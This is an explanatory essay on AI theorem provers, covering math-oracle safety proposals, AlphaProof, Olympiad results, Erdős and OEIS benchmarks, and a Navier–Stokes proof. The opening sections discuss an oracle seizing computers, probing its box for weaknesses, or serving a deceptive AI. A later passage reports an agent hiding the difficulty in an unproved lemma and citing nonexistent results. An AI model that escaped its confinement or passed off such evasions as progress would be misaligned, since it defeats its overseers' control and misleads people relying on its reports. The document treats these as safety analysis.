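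Sarma and Hay's case for such work is partly defensive. A flaw in a math oracle is not very dangerous while people use it only for mathematics. But if the oracle were part of a larger AI that was trying to mislead its users, the AI could exploit the flaw to produce answers that were hard to verify. Sarma and Hay would therefore like proof assistants to check the algebra, and they expect the combined systems to be useful for proving that other parts of an AI work correctly. This is a more modest use of theorem proving than Alice's, and it does not depend on a single bit being enough to save the world.

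Supporters of math oracles have recognized a serious problem with building a strong one. It must find and solve subproblems that nobody gave it, and it would benefit enormously from improving its own ability to solve problems. If its designers were careless, it would have an incentive to take over computers and set them to work on the question, as in Minsky's story. Giving the prover a target fixes only the last line of the proof, so the prover still chooses everything it tries on the way there.

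One proposed remedy lets the oracle improve only by answering a mathematical question. Its designers define an oracle's strength as the probability that it answers a question, drawn at random from a fixed collection, within a fixed number of steps. An oracle that can answer 300 out of 1,000 equally likely questions has a strength of 0.3. They then ask this oracle for a program with a strength of at least 0.31 that shuts down when it has finished, along with a proof, and run that program in the oracle's place. The steps are counted on an idealized mathematical computer, so seizing real computers would not raise the score. Each round would have a cap and a stopping rule. The method does not guarantee safety, because the easiest strong program to find might still probe its box for weaknesses as a side effect of being good at solving problems in general.

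### Research as a set of services

Drexler would avoid much of this by building advanced AI as a large collection of services, including theorem proving, translation and aircraft design, rather than as one system that does everything. He says services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A system that must translate a sentence by a deadline gains nothing from acquiring a power station. Drexler thinks systems that prove theorems need not be agents in the sense that raises such fears, however intelligent they are.

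In the terms used here, a service has a given target and a capped search. Drexler expects strong optimization to make a system safer when its task is bounded in space, time and scope, and when its developers penalize it for the resources it uses and for unintended effects. He does not claim that a system's subject matter guarantees these limits. The penalty is much like the one on machine-hours that stopped the 99.9%-sure agent, and it raises the same questions about how large it should be and what it covers. Minsky's AI is also a theorem prover, but it has no deadline and no penalty for the resources it uses.

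Research as a whole is harder to fit into this picture, and Drexler divides it up. His 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes research and development as a set of relatively narrow technical tasks. In his report, he answers a thought experiment in which an AI told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. He points out that real biomedical research involves many different jobs, such as developing techniques, modeling cells and deciding which projects to fund, and that nobody would develop an AI by treating all of them as one task. People would set the objectives and judge the results, with help from AI tools.

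That leaves the open-ended part of research outside the individual services. Drexler applies this to AI research, where he thinks basic work could be open-ended, fast and self-accelerating even though each task is bounded. In 2019 he expected that defining new tasks would depend on human insight "for some time to come". He also warned that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that people could use the services to build such agents.

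### What proofs on request are good for

Bob uses "useless" to mean useless for preventing a catastrophe, and the evidence for the claim is the experience of one small field whose problems are unusually vague. A cure for malaria would also be useless in this sense. Bob grants that the oracle would put some parts of mathematics decades ahead.

In many areas, people already know which statements they want proved. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form. A trustworthy output of 1 for each hypothesis, meaning that a proof had been verified, would remove that condition from all of them, even if the proof itself were destroyed. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* suggests confining an AI to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as protein folding and writing software to a specification. Companies pay for proofs that their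 software is correct.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a way to save the world using an AI that produces proofs on request. The AI might earn more than $100 billion in fields such as finance and materials science, and this money would fund an international organization to find and stop dangerous AI research. A reader objected that these were two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for using it, and the author agreed. The second plan needs political support, which proofs can't provide, so Bob could accept the first plan without changing his mind.

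For some questions, a "no" is valuable too. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson asked readers what they would ask a genie that answers NP questions, which are roughly yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. The first to reply would have asked whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof of under 500 pages that draws on the existing literature. A truthful "no" would rule out every such proof, whereas a 0 from Alice's oracle doesn't rule out any proof. The question is still worth asking because the proof of November 2026 is, by Landymore's account, far longer than 500 pages.

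Alice's oracle could also do more than she and Bob discuss, because people can ask it more than one question. Many websites protect their data with a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds one of the primes can break the protection. If the number is 2,048 bits long, the smaller prime is less than 2¹⁰²⁴. An attacker could ask the oracle to prove that the number has a prime factor in the lower half of that range, and then to prove that it has none there. One of these statements is true and provable, so two zeros would mean that the oracle had failed to find a proof or withheld one, and a 1 for either would halve the range. After at most 1,024 pairs of questions, the attacker would have the prime, even though the oracle had stayed in its box and only answered the questions it was given.

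## Systems that solve Olympiad problems

Bob complained that even with Alice's provability oracle, people would still have to think up the theorems, which is most of the work. In a mathematics contest, a committee has already done this. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious contest for school students, contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth up to seven points.

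A contestant's task is bounded in all five senses. The committee has fixed the problems, and graders have agreed on how to recognize a solution. Contestants can stop once they have solved everything, and must stop when the session ends. They may use little more than pen, paper, ruler and compass. The committee also knows that every problem has a solution, because it already has at least one. No program can calculate a limit on proof length for every statement, but for these problems the committee's own solutions provide one.

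AI systems have worked on the same Olympiad problems as human contestants, but under looser rules. The first to reach medal level included AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to find proofs in Lean.

### How AlphaProof learns to prove things

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) outlines the method, and the company published the details in *Nature* in November 2025. Chen and Jiang (2026) explain the method step by step in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

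AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. The team therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to do *autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language. It produced some 80 million formal statements from about a million problems. The translations did not all have to be right, because no particular statement mattered and AlphaProof could practice on a mistranslated one by trying to prove or disprove it.

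The system works on a statement one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns either an error or a new *proof state*, which lists what remains to be proved. For 0 + n = n, the tactic `induction n` replaces the goal with two smaller ones, the case where n is 0 and the step from n to next(n). The proof is complete when no goals remain.

A neural network guides the search by estimating which tactics are likely to help in the current state and how many more tactics the proof will need. The program uses these estimates to build a tree of possible continuations. Suppose the network rates induction highest but estimates that the resulting states are ten tactics from a complete proof, while a lower-rated tactic leads to a state that appears to be two away. The program carries those estimates back up the tree and makes more of its next attempts with the lower-rated tactic. It also keeps trying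 branches it has barely explored, in case the estimates are wrong. The method is adapted from AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. If the first case of the induction takes one more tactic and the second takes two, the proof scores −(1 + 2) = −3, not −4. The search also tries the goal that looks hardest first, since the whole proof depends on it.

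This penalty resembles the one on machine-hours that stopped the 99.9%-sure agent, but it depends only on the length of the proof. A three-tactic proof scores −3 whether the search took a second or three days. Other parts of the design limit the work. An attempt ends when Lean reports that no goals remain, and nothing afterwards can change the score, so the prover would gain nothing by checking the proof again. Engineers decide how much computing power the system gets, and the prover can't obtain more because its only actions are tactics, which Lean accepts or rejects.

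Each successful proof or disproof becomes training data for the network. Another program chooses which problems to attempt, favoring those that AlphaProof has never solved or solves only some of the time. Chen and Jiang call this criterion "interestingness", but it doesn't take into account what mathematicians value.

### Training on variants of the target

This kind of learning doesn't work on a problem so hard that every attempt fails. AlphaProof handles such problems by training further during the contest, on easier or related versions of them.

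The hardest problem of the 2024 Olympiad, which only five contestants solved, is a good example. It concerns functions f that take fractions to fractions and meet at least one of two conditions for every x and y:

- adding f(y) to the input x adds y to the output, so f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f turns the number f(x) + y into the number x + f(y)

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. One such function is f(x) = x, for which the sum is always 0. Another is f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. Its sum is 0 if r is a whole number and 2 if it is not. For instance, f(1/2) + f(−1/2) = 3/2 + 1/2 = 2. So the answer is at least two, and a solver still has to show that no function gives more than two different values.

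A language model generates the variants. It may drop a condition, generalize the statement or slightly change an assumption. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Jason Rute relays examples from an interview with Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit. A variant of the problem above might ask about functions on whole numbers, or for a proof that the sum never takes more than ten values. AlphaProof trains on these variants together with the original, and each proof it finds adjusts the network towards tactics that suit this kind of problem. According to Google DeepMind, this loop continued during the contest until the system found a full solution.

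AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem the organizers set. People who worried about math oracles had foreseen that a strong prover would choose its own subproblems. AlphaProof's freedom to do so is narrow, because the target stays the same and the variants matter only as practice for it. Nobody has to judge whether a variant, such as a theorem about even numbers, is interesting. A system that invents conjectures for their own sake needs some other way to tell good ones from bad ones.

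The variants make it harder to predict how much computation a problem will need, because there is always another variant to try. If the system never proves the target, it could keep training on variants forever. In 2024, two problems remained unsolved, and the loop could not have shown when to give up on them.

### From silver to full marks

People translated the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and its companion geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem within 19 seconds of receiving it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. But the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had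 nine hours for all six.

Lean checked AlphaProof's three proofs. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers then scored all four solutions under the IMO's rules. Myers had chaired the committee that selected the problems.

In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their proofs in ordinary language rather than a formal one. Each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Dawn reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score, and that five students beat both systems with full marks. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines informal reasoning with formal proof search in Lean, also performed at gold level that year.

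The Putnam, a contest of twelve college-level problems for undergraduates in North America, was a stricter test of speed in December 2025. A proctor gave the company Axiom Math the problems as each part of the exam began, and its system, AxiomProver, had solved eight by the end. The company let the system keep working after the deadline, and Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the other four as solved in the following days.

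All twelve solutions are in Lean, totaling nearly 12,000 lines, and anyone can rerun the machine check. One problem asks which patterns of rises and falls occur most often when the numbers from 1 to n are put in every possible order. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) says its mathematicians and AxiomProver had the same idea for solving it, one that a person could explain in a couple of paragraphs. The Lean version took 2,054 lines. On another problem, which nearly all of the company's mathematicians failed to solve, AxiomProver succeeded through long calculations that the mathematicians said no human would write.

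AI systems first earned full marks at the Olympiad in July 2026, when Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, announced scores of 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to return solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly forbade human intervention and that the organizers graded the solutions. Dolinar confirmed Huawei's score in a statement quoted in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026).

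The investor Deedy Das then gave the same questions to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four got full marks. Those scores were unofficial, but they suggest that several companies' models could already achieve a perfect result.

| Contest | System | Result | What or who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 | Lean for AlphaProof's three proofs, and people for the score |
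| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems | 35 of 42 each | People |
| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | Gold level | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 8 of 12 in time, 12 in the end | Lean |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems | 42 of 42 each | People |

The best Olympiad scores therefore do not depend on a proof assistant. Ordinary language works well enough for six problems a year because an expert can read a few pages and find the mistakes. Experts could not check a proof of 17 million lines this way, or the millions of attempts that must be scored during AlphaProof's training.

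### What the committee takes care of

Somebody has already solved every contest problem, so if a system fails on one, the failure is due to the system, and more computing or a better idea is a reasonable response. A research conjecture may be false, independent of the axioms, or true but without a proof short enough to find. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, which helps when a conjecture is false but not in the other two cases.

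The committee also settles the wording of each problem, but the formal version can still contain mistakes. PutnamBench is a collection of Putnam problems in Lean that developers use to compare provers. A system called Aleph found mistakes in 15 of its statements, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. Aleph could find them because it had the original English as well as the Lean, and people confirmed every correction. A new research question may not have a settled English version to check the Lean against.

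Chen and Jiang call contest mathematics a "closed world" because Mathlib already contains the concepts that a solution needs, whereas research often requires new definitions. Axiom similarly says that Olympiad contestants have to prove a given statement, while researchers also have to choose the abstraction that makes a problem easy.

That difference is real but less clear-cut than it sounds. One of the Putnam problems is to find the smallest k for which 2,025 k-by-k matrices can be arranged in a ring so that each commutes with its two neighbors and with no other matrix in the ring. Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. Most of Axiom's mathematicians would have approached this through algebra. AxiomProver instead used matrices that project everything onto a single line. Two different such projections commute exactly when their lines are perpendicular,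 which turns the problem into one about 2,025 directions in three-dimensional space. Nobody told the system to take a geometric approach. Proving a fixed statement can involve choosing a useful point of view, and a search scored by a proof checker can find one.

Difficulty is no longer a good way to separate contests from research either. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI model scored only 6 out of 10 in June 2026 on First Proof, a test of previously unseen problems. Within six months, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. An Olympiad score was a poor guide to how soon that would happen. Huawei's perfect score came from an agent built for the contest, with tools for algebra and for drawing figures. In *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, 钟 (2026) says the next challenge is to move to more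 open problems.

Another solution to an Olympiad problem adds very little to mathematics, because the committee had one before the contest began. Solving the problem is useful for ranking the contestants or showing what a system can do. In research, somebody has to think the statement itself is worth proving, a question that contests remove more completely than any other.

AxiomProver has since been used in research, with much the same method. By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers containing its proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language, it translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof, and people write the article. Unlike an Olympiad committee, the researchers choose problems they don't already have solutions to.

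## Erdős problems and other lists of formalized conjectures

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved research problems they would like to see solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered prizes for solving them, from $10 for a minor problem to thousands of dollars for those he thought important or difficult. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website. By August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

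Open problems make good tests for AI because a system can't have memorized a solution that nobody has found. Testing a system on a whole list also shows how often it fails, whereas a company that announces one solved problem need not mention the others its system tried.

### How a conjecture becomes a target

Bloom's website states the problems in English, so a proof checker can't use them directly. Google DeepMind maintains an open-source collection, Formal Conjectures, that states many of them in Lean. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, count 7,559 statements in the collection, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. The rest are solved problems and simpler facts, many of which help test definitions. Contributors also take problems from Wikipedia, research papers, a notebook of problems in group theory and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS),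 a public database of sequences such as the primes.

A contributor writes the conjecture as a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, adds the English version as a comment, and labels the problem as open or solved. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof. If the problem is to find the smallest n with some property, for example, the file has a second blank for the number, and a solver has to fill it in and prove that it is right.

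Contributors also decide how strong a statement to pose. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. The collection can state the full conjecture alongside the known cases up to size 664 and the first open case, size 668. Finding a single grid of size 668 would be a new result, though a much smaller one than proving the full conjecture.

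People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. AlphaProof also tries to prove or disprove the statements, because an unexpectedly easy proof often means the Lean version of a statement is wrong. Checks like these have led to 291 corrections.

The collection keeps changing, which makes it hard to compare systems tested months apart. Firsching and colleagues therefore froze a set of 100 open statements. The first attempts, on modest budgets, solved none. Seventeen are now marked as solved.

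### Nine proofs from 353 statements

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) attempted all 353 Erdős statements that Formal Conjectures contained in early February 2026. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, has four designs, labeled A to D.

Agent A runs a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop with Lean. The model edits a file, Lean reports any errors in it, and the model tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the model leaves notes in the file for the next session. Several copies work independently, and all of them stop when one succeeds. Agent B can also pass smaller goals to AlphaProof.

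Agent C keeps a shared pool of partial proofs and builds on the best ones. The kernel rejects all unfinished proofs, so it can't distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones. Instead, a cheaper model ranks the attempts, seven at a time, by how clear, plausible and novel they are. The program converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Agent D combines the shared pool with AlphaProof.

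Tsoukalas and colleagues used agent D for the main test, where it proved or disproved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements (2.5%). It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS (8.9%). Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS*, point out that the nine Erdős statements come from only seven problems. Two of those problems remain open, because the agent settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

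The team then gave the nine solved statements to all four agents, and the basic agent A solved every one. Agent A cost two to five times as much as agent D on two of the harder statements, but about half as much on most of the rest. The team chose these nine because agent D had solved them, so the comparison can't show how many of the other 344 statements agent A would have solved. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor versions of agent A with smaller language models solved any of the nine. Most of the ability therefore seems to have come from the language model and its exchanges with Lean rather than from the more elaborate machinery.

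The successes cluster in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often split into manageable pieces. In a sample of the failures, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also relied on supposedly known results that don't exist. Neither approach could produce an accepted proof, because both left a `sorry` in the file.

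All five bounds were present in this test, and people had set each one. Agent A's instructions include the line "Do NOT give up easily" and a reminder of George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A budget in the surrounding program ends an unsuccessful search. For agent D, it was 3,000 sessions per problem. The program also checks the proofs in isolated sandboxes and lets the agent change only marked parts of the file.

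### From statement to proof: problem 125

Problem 125, which had been open since 1996, concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, such as 13, which is 111 in base 3. Set B contains the numbers that use only 0 and 1 in base 4, such as 21, which is 111 in base 4. The set A + B contains every sum of a number from A and a number from B, including 13 + 21 = 34.

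The question is how common these sums are. For any N, we can work out what share of the numbers below N belong to A + B. As N grows, this share may keep rising and falling. The *lower density* is the lowest level that it keeps coming back to, and the problem asks whether that level is above zero. With the definitions of A and B shortened, the Lean file contains this:

```
theorem target : answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by sorry
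```

The agent may replace `default` with True or False, and `sorry` with a proof. The sign ↔ means "exactly when", so if the agent chooses False, the theorem becomes the claim that the lower density is not positive.

That claim turned out to be correct. The proof uses powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Any number a from A is 243 times some whole number s, plus a remainder given by its last five base-3 digits. The remainder is at most 121, which is 11111 in base 3. Likewise, any number b from B is 256 times some t, plus a remainder of at most 85. Since 256 = 243 + 13, we get

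a + b = 243(s + t) + 13t + (at most 206).

Any sum below 486, which is twice 243, must have s + t equal to 0 or 1, so t is at most 1 and the terms after the first add up to at most 13 + 206 = 219. That gives two choices for s + t and at most 220 values for the rest, so A + B contains at most 440 of the 486 integers from 0 to 485, or about 91%.

The proof repeats this step at increasingly large scales. The number s + t is in A + B, so the losses multiply from one scale to the next. There are always larger powers of 3 and 4 whose ratio is even closer to 1, and with the right ones each round multiplies the share by at most 0.99. After 1,000 rounds the share is below 0.00005. It therefore gets arbitrarily close to zero at some scales, so the lower density is zero.

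Tsoukalas and colleagues show how an agent with access to AlphaProof reached this result. The model set the answer to False and wrote four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth, which still contained the main difficulty. The model then split that lemma into parts, including one that finds powers that are close together and another that handles the gaps they leave, and AlphaProof proved all the parts. A program called SafeVerify checks that a finished proof matches the original statement and uses no forbidden axioms.

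People still had to settle what the question was. An earlier version said only "density", which the Lean file formalized as the share settling down to a single value. After the agent found a proof for that reading, the wording changed to "lower density", and the agent solved the problem again. After the agent had stopped, readers of Bloom's website noticed that the proof leaves open whether the share also keeps coming back to some level above zero.

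### Conjectures about integer sequences

The 492 OEIS conjectures that Tsoukalas and colleagues used have since become a test for other systems. One of them concerns the sum of the remainders when the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to n are each divided by n. The conjecture is that this sum never exceeds (n² − 1)/2, rounded down. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, so the sum is 10 and the bound is 12. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proved the conjecture for $86, with a long argument that draws on several areas of number theory.

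Adamczewski (2026) argues in *OEIS OPEN* that conjectures like this are relatively hard to misformalize. They generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations, so they rely on few definitions that could be wrong. The database also lists the first terms of each sequence. Tsoukalas and colleagues had required their agent to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first terms before it attempted the conjecture. In the example above, this check would catch a definition that gave 9 for n = 5.

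Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, gave ordinary language models some simple tools and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. AlphaProof Nexus settled only 9%, but the model inside it was two to three months older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 each. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

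Solutions found by Claude Opus 4.8 cost $10 on average, not counting its 345 failed attempts. If each of those used the full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution. The budget is also somewhat arbitrary. Spending ten times as much settles roughly another 10% of the conjectures, and Adamczewski found no clear level at which the gains stop.

It is less clear how much the solutions matter. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's entry lists no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. A conjecture can be open because nobody has tried to settle it rather than because many people have failed, and Adamczewski thinks most of these had received little attention.

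The scoring also leaves out some results that mathematicians would value. A model gets credit only for proving a conjecture or its negation. If it showed that the conjecture implied a famous unsolved one, mathematicians might consider that the best result to be expected for now, but the model would score nothing.

### Problems that were already solved

An "open" problem may also have a solution that people have forgotten. Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left university before finishing, began giving Erdős problems to chatbots in late 2025. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which he described as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and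 admitted that he had now made this mistake twice. By 4 January, he and Price had a solution to problem 728, and nobody found an earlier one.

Problems listed as open often turned out to have solutions in the literature already. When Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open, they solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Of the 17 frozen statements in Formal Conjectures that are no longer open, three had a solution in the literature all along.

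Finding a lost paper is useful, but a proof checker can't distinguish it from a discovery, because a proof from 1977 passes the same test as a new one. A checker can therefore confirm that someone has met the goal "prove this statement", but not the goal "prove something new". Checking for novelty requires somebody to know or search the literature, and a failed search doesn't show that no earlier proof exists.

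### The unit distance problem

The most important Erdős problem that AI had solved by the summer of 2026 was the *unit distance problem*, which dates from 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A three-by-three grid of points with unit spacing has 12 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid has 180. More elaborate arrangements produce more pairs from the same number of points. According to Physics World, Erdős thought the limit was n raised to the power 1 + C/log log(n), for some positive constant C. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

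On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found arrangements with more pairs than that. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. The disproof used ideas from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result, and Bloom and three others had used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

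Quanta Magazine describes problem 333, on the same list, as not particularly important. Many of the solved problems lie somewhere in between. Price got a chatbot to solve problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Terence Tao says that everyone who worked on the problem had started with the same sequence of moves. The chatbot instead used a formula that was well known in related areas. Experts then had to work through its poorly written proof to understand it.

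Bloom has criticized the use of his website to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and how much effort people have put into them. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to well-known techniques. So Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open problems for a new test. He included a problem only if a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

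Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four solved none.

| List | System | Limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus, agent D | 3,000 sessions | 2.5% |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
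| 100 of the same OEIS conjectures | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |
| 68 Erdős problems chosen by Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | $300 | 3% |
| 68 Erdős problems chosen by Bloom | Claude Fable 5 | $300 | 0% |

Claude Fable 5's score fell from 44% to 0% when the list changed, even though the budget per problem was larger. Bloom's 68 problems are much harder on the whole, so the similar scores of AlphaProof Nexus and GPT-6 Astra don't mean the two systems are equally good.

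GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but its run on the full list cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets solved three more problems and brought the total cost to more than $220,000. Some of those solutions cost more than $300, so whether a problem counted as solvable had depended on the search's spending cap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems in Bloom's hardest selection as solved by 29 October, many of them in a mass release of proofs by OpenAI.

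### What the list-makers decide

*Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that lets people try to prove formal statements without their own research team. Anyone can send it a Lean file with `sorry` in place of a proof and get back a completed proof if the system finds one. The service runs on an openly available model and proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. Users still have to supply the formal statement, and lists of formalized conjectures provide many that are already written.

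The choice of problems depends first on what Lean can express. Number theory and combinatorics make up more than half of Formal Conjectures, partly because Mathlib covers them well and partly because Erdős and other well-known sources favored them. A problem that is easy to state in Lean can still take a great deal of work to prove there. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof depended on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain.

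Someone must also have judged the question worth writing down. Erdős made that judgment for his problems, though he sometimes worded them ambiguously, and Bloom had to choose the most sensible version. At the OEIS, volunteer editors reject contrived sequences. Bloom calls his selection of 68 problems "very personal and subjective" and says it favors his own interests as well as Erdős's. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

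For the OEIS list, a language model, Gemini, made part of this judgment. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were nontrivial, mathematically interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. The success rates on that list therefore apply to conjectures chosen partly because they looked provable. Gemini chose only among conjectures that people had proposed, and nobody has reported how well its judgments of what is interesting match those of mathematicians.

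## The Navier–Stokes search by 10,000 agents

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute published the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the best-known list of open problems in mathematics, and offered a million dollars for each solution. Only one had been solved by September 2026, when OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on the other six. In under four days the agents found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The official wording of the problem allows four different answers, and the agents' answer was not the one many mathematicians most wanted.

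### Four statements, of which one is enough

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, including the part that comes from moving to where the flow is faster or slower. The terms on the right are, in order, friction, whose strength depends on the viscosity ν; differences in the pressure p; and any outside force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A second equation, div u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed.

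Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. They call this *blowup*, or a singularity. A toy equation for a single number y shows how it can happen:

y′ = y² − y + f

The term y² makes y grow, −y acts as friction, and f is a push from outside. Without a push, y shrinks toward zero if it starts at ½, but becomes infinite after about 0.69 units of time if it starts at 2. In a real fluid, the term (u·∇)u also grows with the square of the speed, while friction grows only in proportion to the speed. But friction also gets stronger as a swirl gets smaller, so it is far from obvious which effect is stronger.

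The official description, by Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of these statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | Unlimited | Smooth | For some start and some force, no flow stays smooth forever |
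| D | Repeating in every direction | Smooth | The same as C |

A and C could both be true, if fluids always stay smooth when undisturbed and only a carefully chosen force can make them blow up. At least one must be true. If A is false, some starting flow blows up with no force at all, which proves C because zero is a smooth force. Still, nobody could tell beforehand whether a proof of either was within reach. Fefferman offered the choice to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

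The agents proved C, and D along with it.

### Keeping the force smooth

Making a fluid blow up is easy if the force f can be anything. You can choose a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equations, and let f be whatever makes the two sides equal. But f usually becomes infinite too. In the toy equation, suppose y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. Then y′ and y² are both 1/(1 − t)² and cancel, but the friction is left over, so f has to be 1/(1 − t). If we add ½ to y, the new terms cancel the leftover friction, and f is ¼ at all times. The force is then smooth, even though y still becomes infinite.

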